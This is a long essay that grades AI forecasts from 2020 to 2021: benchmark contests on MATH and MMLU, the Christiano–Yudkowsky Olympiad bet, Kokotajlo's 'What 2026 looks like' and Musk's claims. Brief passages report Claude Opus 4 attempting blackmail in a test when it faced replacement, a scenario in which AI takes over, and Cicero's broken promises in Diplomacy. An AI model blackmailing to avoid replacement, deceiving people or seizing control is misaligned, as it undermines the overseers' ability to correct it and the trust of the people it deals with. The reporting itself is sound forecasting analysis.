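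The exponent is much less certain than the conclusion. A line through the two GPT-3 scores gives about 10²⁹ parameters, and an S-curve through the GPT-2 scores gives about 10¹⁹. Even 10¹⁹ parameters is tens of millions of times GPT-3's size.

The paper concludes that strong results on MATH would require "new algorithmic advancements", but it treats MATH as an exception. It predicts that larger models will solve a test of logical reading soon, and a test of programming after a few more orders of magnitude, if the trends hold.

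*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* also tested one of the techniques that later worked, having a model write out a solution before giving its answer. This lowered the largest GPT-2 model's accuracy from 6.9% to 5.3%. The paper suggested that one early mistake might have thrown off everything that followed, and that written steps might help once models made fewer mistakes.

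### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley and one of the paper's authors, wanted to know how fast other people expected AI to progress. In August 2021 his research group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a website where forecasters win money for being accurate. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

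Two of the tests were MATH and MMLU. The other two were vision tests, one on recognising what is happening in short videos (Something Something v2) and one on classifying small pictures subtly altered to fool the system (an adversarial version of CIFAR-10).

The central forecasts for MATH were about 13% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had expected slower progress and thought most of his colleagues expected even less.

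| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given 90% probability. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, they had considered it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH. Progress was slower than expected only on the test with altered pictures.

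The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google announced on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the 2022 forecast. If Google had announced it a day later, the 2022 forecast would have missed by less, but Minerva's score would still have been far above the forecasts for 2023 and 2024.

A year later, the record on MATH was 69.6%, set by a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, and the record on MMLU was 86.4%, set by GPT-4 itself (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The MMLU score was close to the 89.8% that the test's creators estimated for experts in each subject. The contest asked for the best score to date, so the MATH forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were also too low. Models passed the 52% forecast for June 2025 at least two years early.

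Weak incentives and limits on the forecasting website may have contributed to the errors. The average payout was only about $80 per test, and the website limited how wide a range of outcomes forecasters could enter. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who had no such limit. Their forecast for 2026 still gave only about a one in four chance of a MATH score higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

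### Whether forecasters learned from the miss

In July 2022, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group working out why the language model Minerva had done so well and what could be improved. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), he then predicted scores of 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU by June 2023. The scores turned out to be 69.6% and 86.4%. The combined forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was slightly better than his. Steinhardt was judging his own performance and settled doubtful cases himself, but the scores were not in dispute.

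The Hypermind forecasters did worse again. They predicted about 64% on MATH, which was reasonable, but only 72.5% on MMLU. Steinhardt had pointed out that a model that matched Minerva in science and DeepMind's Chinchilla in everything else would already score about 74%.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and specialists in the relevant subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened by 2024. On average, superforecasters had given the outcome on MATH a probability of 9.3% and the outcome on MMLU 7.2%, while AI specialists had given them 21.4% and 25%. The participants were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't expect slow progress in all technology.

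The superforecasters did poorly partly because they missed recent news. In the first round, the median superforecaster's 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had reached or was about to reach. These forecasts were made too late to be assessed in this report, but they show that the bias toward low forecasts persisted after the first big surprise.

### The Olympiad bet

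Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected AI to improve fairly smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. In a long online discussion in November 2021, they looked for a prediction on which they clearly disagreed and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the best school-age mathematicians. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. They have to write full proofs, which are much harder to produce than the short answers in MATH. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that about 8% of contestants win gold.

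Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 at less than 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano then went through ten past papers and found that four correct solutions were enough for gold more often than he had remembered. He could imagine a machine winning gold in two of those ten years, and he thought it would be difficult but possible in another four. He raised his estimate to 8%, about the same as the Metaculus forecast at the time.

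Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded the final terms early the next year:

- An AI built before the contest wins gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. The time limits and most other rules were those of the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for testing AI on the Olympiad, but the developer didn't have to release the AI publicly.
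- An AI built before the contest solves the hardest problem in one of those years. Christiano gave this 4%, and Yudkowsky never named a figure. The hardest problem would normally be number 6. It would be number 3 if number 6 was geometry, or if number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things).

Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility, measured in bits, rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had given the event twice Christiano's probability. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

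In 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. But they took up to three days on some problems, as a comment on *AI achieves silver medal standard* noted, so they would have exceeded the time limit even with a gold score. They solved problem 6, which was algebra, but not problem 3, which Christiano's rule counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics.

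### The results of July 2025

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6 (Willison, 2025).

The main difference was who marked the proofs. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists mark its proofs. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked DeepMind's by the same criteria they used for students, according to IT-Online. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. DeepMind's result is therefore better for settling the bet. Its model also kept to the official time limit and worked in ordinary language,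 according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*.

| Event, in 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No figure | Did not happen |

On the first part, Yudkowsky gets his one bit. A prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and it did so after Christiano confirmed the result. In a clarification on the market's page, Christiano had noted some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 Olympiad or the end of 2025, but DeepMind's result met the earlier deadline.

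Christiano was right about the second part. Problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under his rule, and neither company's model solved it. He earns very little credit for this, since he had put a 96% chance on AI failing to solve the hardest problem and Yudkowsky had not disagreed. Still, he had said that his real intuition was about the hardest problems, and that gold depended too much on which problems came up. The cutoff for gold in 2025 was 35 points, and a single lost mark would have changed the result of the main bet.

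On the five-verdict scale, the gold medal counts as "on time", because it came within the years the two men had named, and a solution to the hardest problem counts as "not by the scoring date". Neither man predicted a gold medal. Yudkowsky gave it only a 16% chance, and a single event can't show whether that was a good estimate, though it was closer to the outcome than most people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the event a 2.3% chance and AI specialists 8.6%.

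### Where the extra marks came from

Google built Minerva from PaLM and made three other changes that mattered. Each was fairly simple, and forecasters were so wrong partly because Google combined them all in one system.

The first was to put a few worked solutions in the prompt, so that the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. GPT-2 had done worse with this technique, but PaLM gained roughly 5 to 25 points on a range of tasks and about 40 on a test of school arithmetic problems.

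Google also trained the model on more mathematics, using 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and web pages, including mathematical notation that earlier collections had often thrown away. The MATH paper had already shown that a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on the paper's own 23 gigabytes of exercises, could match a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but had not seen the exercises.

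Finally, Google had Minerva answer each question many times and took the most common answer. This works because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so the wrong answers are spread out. According to Steinhardt, this added almost 17 percentage points. Without it, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still far above the forecast of 13% but below the 40% that had seemed to require 10³⁵ parameters.

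Minerva could have scored higher with a better way of choosing among its answers. When a smaller version with 62 billion parameters made 256 attempts at each problem, it reached the right answer by correct reasoning at least once on at least 68% of the problems, but taking its most common answer got only about 43% right.

For its 2023 record, OpenAI also trained on problems with checkable answers. It had GPT-4 attempt problems from the MATH training set, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. OpenAI meant this only to teach a tidy format, but Steinhardt thinks it probably improved the reasoning as well. He guesses that it accounted for about 8 points of the gain over Minerva. He attributes another 11 to GPT-4's larger size, additional training text and better balance between the two, and subtracts one because GPT-4 had less specialised mathematical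 training.

Reasoning models later took this much further through reinforcement learning on large numbers of checkable problems. The Gemini system that won gold was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematical problems and proofs. It also explored several approaches at once before settling on a solution, a method similar to Minerva's voting but more sophisticated.

### What an early success says about scale

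Experts calculated in 2021 that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH, and a model with about 5 × 10¹¹ passed that score the following year. The calculation assumed that the models of 2021 would be made larger without any other change, and nobody has shown that this would have worked. The experts said a better method was needed, and better methods were much of what changed, so the result does not clearly support the strong scaling hypothesis.

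They overestimated how hard those methods would be to find. Planned Obsolescence reads their paper as implying that good scores would take a while. Worked examples in a prompt, better-chosen text and a vote among answers are modest inventions, and some people would call them engineering rather than new algorithms. The forecast is too vague to score because the paper gave no date, but the paper's reasoning about scale has held up better than the number alone suggests.

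Model size also mattered, and it mattered far more once the other changes were in place. Minerva's larger version had 8.7 times as many parameters as its smaller one and scored 7 points higher, or about 7.5 points for each tenfold increase, compared with about 1.3 for the GPT-2 models. The comparison is rough, because a model that solves half the problems is probably close to solving more of the rest than a model that solves almost none. But it suggests that the straight-line forecast failed so badly because the new methods made the line steeper. Greater size probably also made the methods work better, since writing out steps helps only if a model can get most of them right.

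MMLU gives the strong hypothesis better support. GPT-3 scored 43.9% with a few examples in its prompt, Gopher 60.0%, Chinchilla 67.5% and GPT-4 86.4%. None of these scores relied on written reasoning or voting, and Steinhardt concluded that GPT-4's gain came mainly from scale. Parameter count was not the only factor, since Chinchilla outscored the much larger Gopher. Models seem to gain knowledge of many subjects from more text and more compute, with little extra help.

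Before the result, Christiano wrote that an early gold medal would be evidence that progress depended on engineering effort and social factors, and not on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling". Yudkowsky had guessed that automated mathematics needed a better algorithm and not just a bigger investment. By the standards both men set in advance, the gold medal counts somewhat against the strong hypothesis.

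But both had been thinking mainly of specialised theorem provers, which write proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. DeepMind's 2024 systems worked this way. The model that won gold a year later was a version of the company's general-purpose language model, and it wrote its proofs in English. That part of the outcome is closer to what believers in scale had predicted in 2020.

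## Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022 to 2026

In August 2021, while Steinhardt's contestants were predicting scores on four tests, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried to forecast the whole course of AI over the next five years. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is written as a story with a chapter for each year. It is the most detailed forecast of the period, and covers revenue, chip factories, propaganda and how chatbots would talk about their feelings, as well as what models would be able to do.

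A reader who graded the first three chapters in 2025 judged slightly more than half of their claims completely right. Kokotajlo did best on technology. He foresaw that developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on making them work longer on each answer. He did worst on propaganda. He also expected enthusiasm for chatbots to fade in 2024, when ChatGPT's audience roughly tripled.

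### The story, year by year

Kokotajlo wrote the chapter for 2022 first, then assumed that everything in it had happened and wrote the chapter for 2023, and so on. He meant each chapter as his best guess at what would come next, but he admitted having to make a lot up and expected reality to depart from the story quickly. He wrote that anyone who later held the differences against him should produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had turned out better.

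Much of the story relies on what he called "bureaucracies", programs that call a language model many times, give each call a small job and pass the results along as text. To buy a USB stick, for example, one call might search for products, another compare reviews and a third place the order.

| Year | Main events in the story |
|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3 is obsolete. The big laboratories have models of similar size that also handle images and video. Chatbots are fun but erratic, and people pay for them. Programmers build the first bureaucracies, which aren't very useful yet. |
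| 2023 | The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Revenue covers that cost within about a year. The hype is "insane", but most new apps don't work. Self-driving cars still seem far off. |
| 2024 | Nobody releases anything substantially bigger. The hype fades, the chip shortage eases, and the United States and China fight over chips. Governments, campaigns and companies use AI for propaganda and censorship. |
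| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. Developers make models run longer before answering. Safety researchers set traps for models and get confusing results. |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful work, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. The internet splits into territories with their own propaganda. Economic growth has not sped up. |

Kokotajlo expected a more extreme future than these chapters suggest. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, he said that his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029, and that AI takes over the world in his unfinished chapter for 2027. He suspected that many readers who expected decades of slower progress had agreed with the story without noticing where it was heading. Even if the published chapters prove accurate, they can confirm only the less dramatic part of his view.

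### How a reader graded 2022 to 2024

The grades come from *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. The grader listed everything in the forecast's first three chapters that could reasonably count as a prediction, including the remark that "the hype is building". He found 33 claims, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which he was testing on the same task, found two more that he accepted.

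He gave each claim a correctness score of 0 (wrong), 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) or 2 (right). He also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 means it was already generally known, 2 that it was expert consensus, 3 that it was speculative but on trend, and 5 that there was no trend to go by.

| Grade | 2022 chapter | 2023 chapter | 2024 chapter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
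| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The post gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which don't match its yearly figures. Those totals would fit the original 33 claims, so the grader probably forgot to update them after adding the other two. A commenter noticed the mistake but gave the overall total as 37 instead of 35. The post's average correctness score of 1.43 also looks slightly high, since the yearly figures imply 1.34.

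The share of claims that were completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each chapter of the forecast builds on the last.

The scores are only a rough guide. The grader spent about an hour on them and "mostly went off my intuition", with an occasional quick search. He changed several after showing them to the forecaster Eli Lifland, but Lifland didn't check every claim carefully and was by then Kokotajlo's colleague. The 35 claims also aren't independent, because those about hype, start-ups and revenue all depend on language models becoming popular.

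### Training runs and revenue

Three claims impressed the grader most. Two were about 2024, when Kokotajlo expected no substantially bigger models and thought the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The grader compared this figure with the 3.5 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek's V3, until a reader pointed out that Grok-2 had used about 3 × 10²⁵.

Kokotajlo's claim was about the largest training run, so neither model is the right comparison. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest at the start of 2024 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations, and Llama 3.1 405B came fairly close in July. His figure was therefore almost exact for publicly known models, though probably too low for those still in training. Grok 3 used six to nine times as much compute and came out in February 2025, so xAI must have done much of the work in 2024.

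The other impressive claim was that by 2023 revenue would pay back training costs within about a year. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an Asterisk magazine interview with Kokotajlo about his record, Collier (2026) noted that OpenAI's revenue had passed an annual rate of $2 billion by the end of 2023, while the best models cost more than $100 million to train. The claim was right, but the companies weren't necessarily profitable, because they also had to pay staff and run the models for customers.

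He did less well on hardware. He put the chip battle in his chapter for 2024, but the United States restricted chip exports to China much earlier, in October 2022. He also expected enough new factories to open to ease the chip shortage in 2024. The grader counted seven that had opened since 2022. Only three of them seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that he had overestimated how fast companies could build factories.

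He rejected her suggestion that he was generally too optimistic about the physical world, and pointed out that he had predicted no self-driving cars. This is a weak defence, because Waymo was already selling driverless rides in 2023. But it does suggest that he was sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic about the physical world.

### Chatbots and the hype that was supposed to fade

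In the story, chatbots become popular in 2022, public excitement peaks in 2023, and growth slows in 2024 because nearly everyone who wants a chatbot already has one. People start to joke about lonely men whose only friend is a chatbot.

The beginning of Kokotajlo's forecast was only just right. He admitted he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. He had also been "feeling mildly bad" about giving chatbots such a large role until he saw how people received ChatGPT at the end of the year.

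The predicted slowdown in user growth didn't happen. OpenAI's Sam Altman said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. The grader listed the slowdown among the worst claims, although one reader thought it "completely on the money". That reader had a point about the mood, since many people in 2024 complained that progress had stalled and that apps had not lived up to their promises. But Kokotajlo had explained the fading hype by saying the market was nearly full, which the growth in users contradicts. On the five-verdict scale, slower user growth counts as "not by the scoring date".

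### Models that write notes to themselves and use tools

Kokotajlo reasoned that a language model's single prediction is like a snap judgment. A model could do better if it wrote notes to itself and used them in its next prediction, building up a "stream of consciousness". He told Collier that researchers later called this idea chain of thought, and he counts it as a success.

Kokotajlo correctly predicted that models would reason by writing notes to themselves, but he underestimated how soon it would work. His chapter for 2024 wrongly predicted that the notes would still disappoint even after fine-tuning, because the models would get distracted and write gibberish. Google's Minerva was using written reasoning to solve competition problems by mid-2022, and OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. His prediction that developers in 2025 would care mainly about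 making models "run longer" was on time, since the leading companies all had reasoning models by then. The 2024 error fits the grader's impression that Kokotajlo was too cautious about what models would be able to do.

Kokotajlo also expected gains from elaborate bureaucracies, a more complicated mechanism than developers needed at first. A reasoning model can produce its notes in one long answer without any surrounding program. Systems in which several models divide up the work and check each other also came into wider use, and he regards them as fulfilling the idea.

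His claims about tools were closer on timing. He wrote that in 2022 programmers would build the first libraries for combining prompts, while people dreamed of assistants that could shop online or build a personal website. LangChain, a popular library of this kind, appeared in October 2022. OpenAI let ChatGPT call outside services through plug-ins in March 2023, and in January 2025 it released Operator, which could shop in a web browser under a user's supervision. He correctly predicted that such programs would exist in 2022 but not yet be very useful.

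### Diplomacy came three years early

Kokotajlo thought that an AI would reach expert level at Diplomacy in 2025. In this game, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Kokotajlo expected developers to build a giant pretrained model into a larger system and train that system by reinforcement learning, partly in games against people.

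Meta announced such a player, Cicero, on 22 November 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 games of an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero first predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversations so far. A planning program then chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is talking to, and a language model writes a message that fits those moves. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical or would reveal too much. The language model was trained further on more than 40,000 human games, including the players' conversations.

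Kokotajlo was broadly right, including about the reason for using human play. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a program trained only against copies of itself did badly with people, because it never learned what human allies expect. But Cicero's language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, about a sixty-fifth of GPT-3's, and most of its strategic skill came from the separate planner. Its success is therefore weak evidence that larger models are enough.

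Cicero also did not lead to the general assistants Kokotajlo had expected. Meta AI (2022) acknowledged that Cicero could play only Diplomacy. Developers later built agents by training language models on mathematics, programming and web research, and Kokotajlo told Collier that his story about games was "totally wrong". He had not considered how much it would cost to process the images in most video games, or how little extra revenue a game-playing assistant would bring in.

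Whether Cicero played "as well as human experts" depends on what counts as playing well. Kokotajlo thought it was "kind of cheating" because, as he recalled, Cicero matched people only when they didn't know they were facing a machine. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested something similar by telling players that a computer was taking part and asking them to guess which opponents it controlled. By the end of a game the guesses were fairly accurate, with an F-score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses or false alarms). Cicero still won 20 of 24 games.

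Cicero filled every seat that a person didn't, which gave it 99 of the 168 seats. If it had only matched the human players' skill, it would have won about 14 games. Its 20 wins are therefore a strong result, though less lopsided than they look, and they suggest that its success did not depend on secrecy.

Cicero's skill lay mostly in choosing moves. People who tried to persuade another person to change a planned move succeeded 21.1% of the time, while Cicero succeeded with people 10.9% of the time. In games between copies of Cicero, the best form of communication was worth about 0.2 extra supply centres (the territories that decide the winner), while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8. Programs were also excellent at Diplomacy without messages. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and others report that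 two versions of their program Diplodocus ranked first and third in a tournament with 62 people.

Kokotajlo expected Diplomacy programs to be "literally trained to lie". Meta's team instead based Cicero's messages on the moves it planned to make. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. Only about half of the cases their detector flagged were real. The players still suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other.

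### The rest of the 2025 chapter

| Claim for 2025 | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | Early | Cicero did so in 2022, at least in its choice of moves |
| A million gamers flood to a new Diplomacy website | Not by the scoring date | Meta tested Cicero on an existing site |
| Longer running time matters more to developers than size | On time | All the leading companies released reasoning models |
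| Developers get better at making models learn while in use | Too vague to score | Kokotajlo named no test of success |
| Safety researchers set traps for models, with confusing results | On time | Several teams did, and people argued over the results |
| AI produces almost no helpful ideas for safety research | Too vague to score | Readers could disagree about what is helpful |
| AI writes most of a LessWrong post that scores over 100 points | Not by the scoring date | Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier remembers one |
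| Training a given model costs a hundredth of what it did in 2020 | Early | Algorithms improved much faster than he assumed |

Kokotajlo's prediction about traps was unusually specific. In his story, researchers find situations in which an AI will press a button to kill everyone, but the public isn't shocked, because other researchers can get the same AI to refuse to press it or to explain that Islam is true. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often attempted blackmail in a contrived test in which it was about to be replaced. Critics replied that the researchers had designed the test to produce that result. Kokotajlo later tried the Islam example on ChatGPT and, after a lot of coaxing, mostly got it to say that Islam is true.

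His predicted hundredfold drop in costs combined two tenfold improvements. He expected computing to become ten times cheaper between 2020 and 2025. It became about 15 times cheaper, falling from about $1,260 per petaflop/s-day for GPT-3 to about $85 for Grok 4. He also expected better methods to cut the computation needed for a given result tenfold, or by a factor of about 1.6 a year. He based this on Cotra's forecast and was right to assume faster progress than she did, but he raised her rate by far too little. At Epoch's rate of 3.0 a year, the computation needed would fall about 240-fold over five years. Even a much lower rate would have brought the hundredfold drop in cost before 2025.

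### Propaganda and censorship

Kokotajlo gave propaganda more space than any other social effect. In his chapter for 2024, Russia uses language models to produce it cheaply, and political campaigns train models on polls to learn which articles change people's opinions. Recommendation systems steer users away from hate speech, and chatbots are rewarded for persuading people to hold "better views". He mentions in passing that this helps shape the election of Kamala Harris, who lost to Donald Trump.

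By 2026 in the story, the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin each control a part of the internet, and most people stay within one of the four. Mormons help build a conservative version with its own email, social network and payment system.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". There was some AI propaganda, but less than he had feared. Elon Musk bought Twitter and Trump founded Truth Social, but neither depended on AI, and many left-wing users stayed on Twitter. He thinks he extended a trend that then reversed. In 2021, technology companies seemed to favour the left in their moderation, but they later did less of this, and some of their leaders supported Trump.

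The scheme is also technically difficult, because a company training a model to change opinions needs to measure whether each person's opinion has changed, quickly enough to use the result as a reward. That is much harder than measuring a click. Collier added that companies had found it surprisingly hard to give a model a subtle political slant, because models trained on similar texts tend to end up with similar views.

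There is little direct evidence either way. Kokotajlo says he has "huge error bars", because the people running fake accounts don't publish their results and the platforms share little data. He thinks it's possible that the effect was as large as he predicted and nobody has noticed. A commenter on the interview argued that he had been right, because chatbots flatter their users and recommendation systems decide what people see. But companies were already designing products to hold people's attention in 2021, so counting this as a success would make the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

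The 2024 claims about publicly visible events count as "not by the scoring date". For example, there is no good evidence that AI-run fake accounts were promoting much of the political content Americans saw. The claim that companies quietly trained chatbots to change people's politics is too vague to score without access to the companies, although Kokotajlo noted that no whistleblower had reported it.

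The 2026 chapter covers a period after the scoring date. In his interview that year, Kokotajlo counted his prediction that AI assistants would arrive as a success and his prediction of a divided internet as a failure.

### Was this what insiders already believed?

Scott Alexander, the story's best-known admirer, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda as exceptions. Alexander was not a neutral judge, because the post introduced a new scenario that he had helped Kokotajlo write.

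Other readers wondered whether the story had recorded what well-informed people already thought. Kokotajlo partly agrees, recalling that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2021 told him it seemed about right. But he doesn't see this as a criticism, because he argues that good forecasters usually succeed by paying attention to the right subject before others do and then making fairly basic extrapolations.

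The difficulty ratings give the objection some support. The grader multiplied each claim's correctness by its difficulty and got an average of 3.37. Dividing this by the average correctness of 1.43 gives an average difficulty, weighted by correctness, of 2.4. That is between expert consensus and speculation that follows a trend. Every claim the grader marked as wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo was most reliable on the easier claims.

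However, the grader assigned those ratings in 2025, when much of the story seemed obvious in hindsight. Most forecasters also didn't share the insiders' view in 2021, judging by the low scores Steinhardt's contestants predicted. The objection reduces the credit Kokotajlo deserves for originality, but he still put the view in writing, with dates, when almost nobody else did.

Luck is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo wrote the story for a workshop on such scenarios, and people remember his partly because it turned out well. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". His next forecast, AI 2027, is a better test. After the scoring date, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on AI 2027's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

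## What Musk, Altman and Sutskever said in public

Kokotajlo published his story on an internet forum and explained his reasoning at length. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever, who had all helped found OpenAI in 2015, made predictions of only a sentence or two each but reached far more people. Musk predicted that AI would be vastly smarter than people by mid-2025, which did not happen. Sutskever expected language models to start handling images in 2021, and within a week OpenAI presented one that could draw. Altman said programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Programs did both by then, though people still had to check the results.

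### Musk's five years

In a July 2020 interview with Maureen Dowd of the New York Times, also published by The Irish Times as *Elon Musk*, Musk said "we're headed toward a situation where AI is vastly smarter than humans" and put this "less than five years from now", or before July 2025. He added that this did not necessarily mean everything would go to hell by then, only that things would get "unstable or weird".

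Newspapers mostly repeated the first part of Musk's claim. In *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'*, Cuthbertson (2020) called it a significant revision of earlier estimates.

The verdict on Musk's prediction that AI would be vastly smarter than people is "not by the scoring date". In April 2024 he made a weaker claim, guessing that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2024). Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded a similar statement of his "mostly false", but noted that models were so uneven that it was hard to judge. If AI was not yet smarter than any one person, it was not vastly smarter than people in general.

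| When Musk spoke | Claim about AI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 |
| April 2024 | Smarter than every human on Earth | April 2029 |
| 2025 | Smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 |

Musk's 2024 forecast set a date about five months later than the one he had given Dowd and made a more modest claim, although Fortune described it as an acceleration. In July 2026, after the scoring date, he again said "about five years", this time for AI that exceeds the sum of human intelligence, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

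Musk's remark about things getting weird is too vague to score, but events in July 2025 gave it some support. Grok repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on his social network, and a day or so later his company xAI introduced Grok 4 as the world's most powerful AI model (Fortune, 2025).

Musk was barely a scaling proponent in 2020. He had left OpenAI's board in early 2018, before the company built its first GPT model, and he told Dowd that his confidence came from working with AI at Tesla. He mentioned GPT-3 only to say that it had worried his partner, the singer Grimes, and that he had felt the same way ten years earlier. His company xAI later invested heavily in scaling, but his failed forecast is better evidence about his skill as a forecaster than about the scaling hypothesis.

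### What forecasters thought a month later

In August 2020, LessWrong users posted forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would arrive. They used a tool that let them spread their probability over the years up to 2100 and beyond. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* reports that 14 people took part. Their combined forecast, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047, with November 2033 as the most likely date. The earliest individual median was June 2030.

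Even on a forum where many people took GPT-3 very seriously, nobody thought AGI was more likely than not by the end of 2025. Musk's prediction was far outside the range of these forecasts. The combined forecast gave AGI about a 30% chance by 2036, and because it peaked in 2033, the chance of AGI before 2026 was probably below 10%. Individual forecasts reached 5% at very different dates, one as early as May 2023 and another only in September 2029.

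These numbers are forecasts of different things, because the organisers defined "AGI" loosely. One participant counted only a system that never makes silly mistakes as AGI, and another forecast transformative AI instead.

Some participants started from a simple rule based on how long people had already been trying. If they have tried for *t* years without success, the chance of success in the next *s* years is

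*s* / (*t* + *s*)

If we count from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field got its name, *t* was 64 in 2020. The rule then gives a chance of about 5.4 / 69.4, or 8%, that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025, and a median of 2084. It uses no information about GPT-3 or anything else that happened after 1956.

Kokotajlo, who also took part, relied much more on recent trends and gave a 39% chance of AGI before 2030. Another participant, who posted as SDM, gave 5% because he thought long-term planning would need separate breakthroughs. Kokotajlo replied that if the trends continued, something like a GPT-5 would arrive within three years, a thousand times bigger than GPT-3 and about as good as people at almost any task involving text. OpenAI released GPT-5 after five years, and by the estimate used earlier, training it took about 190 times as much compute as training GPT-3.

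The absence of AGI by the end of 2025 should lower all of these forecasts, but by different amounts. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to AGI by that date and *q* to AGI before 2030, the updated chance of AGI before 2030 is

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

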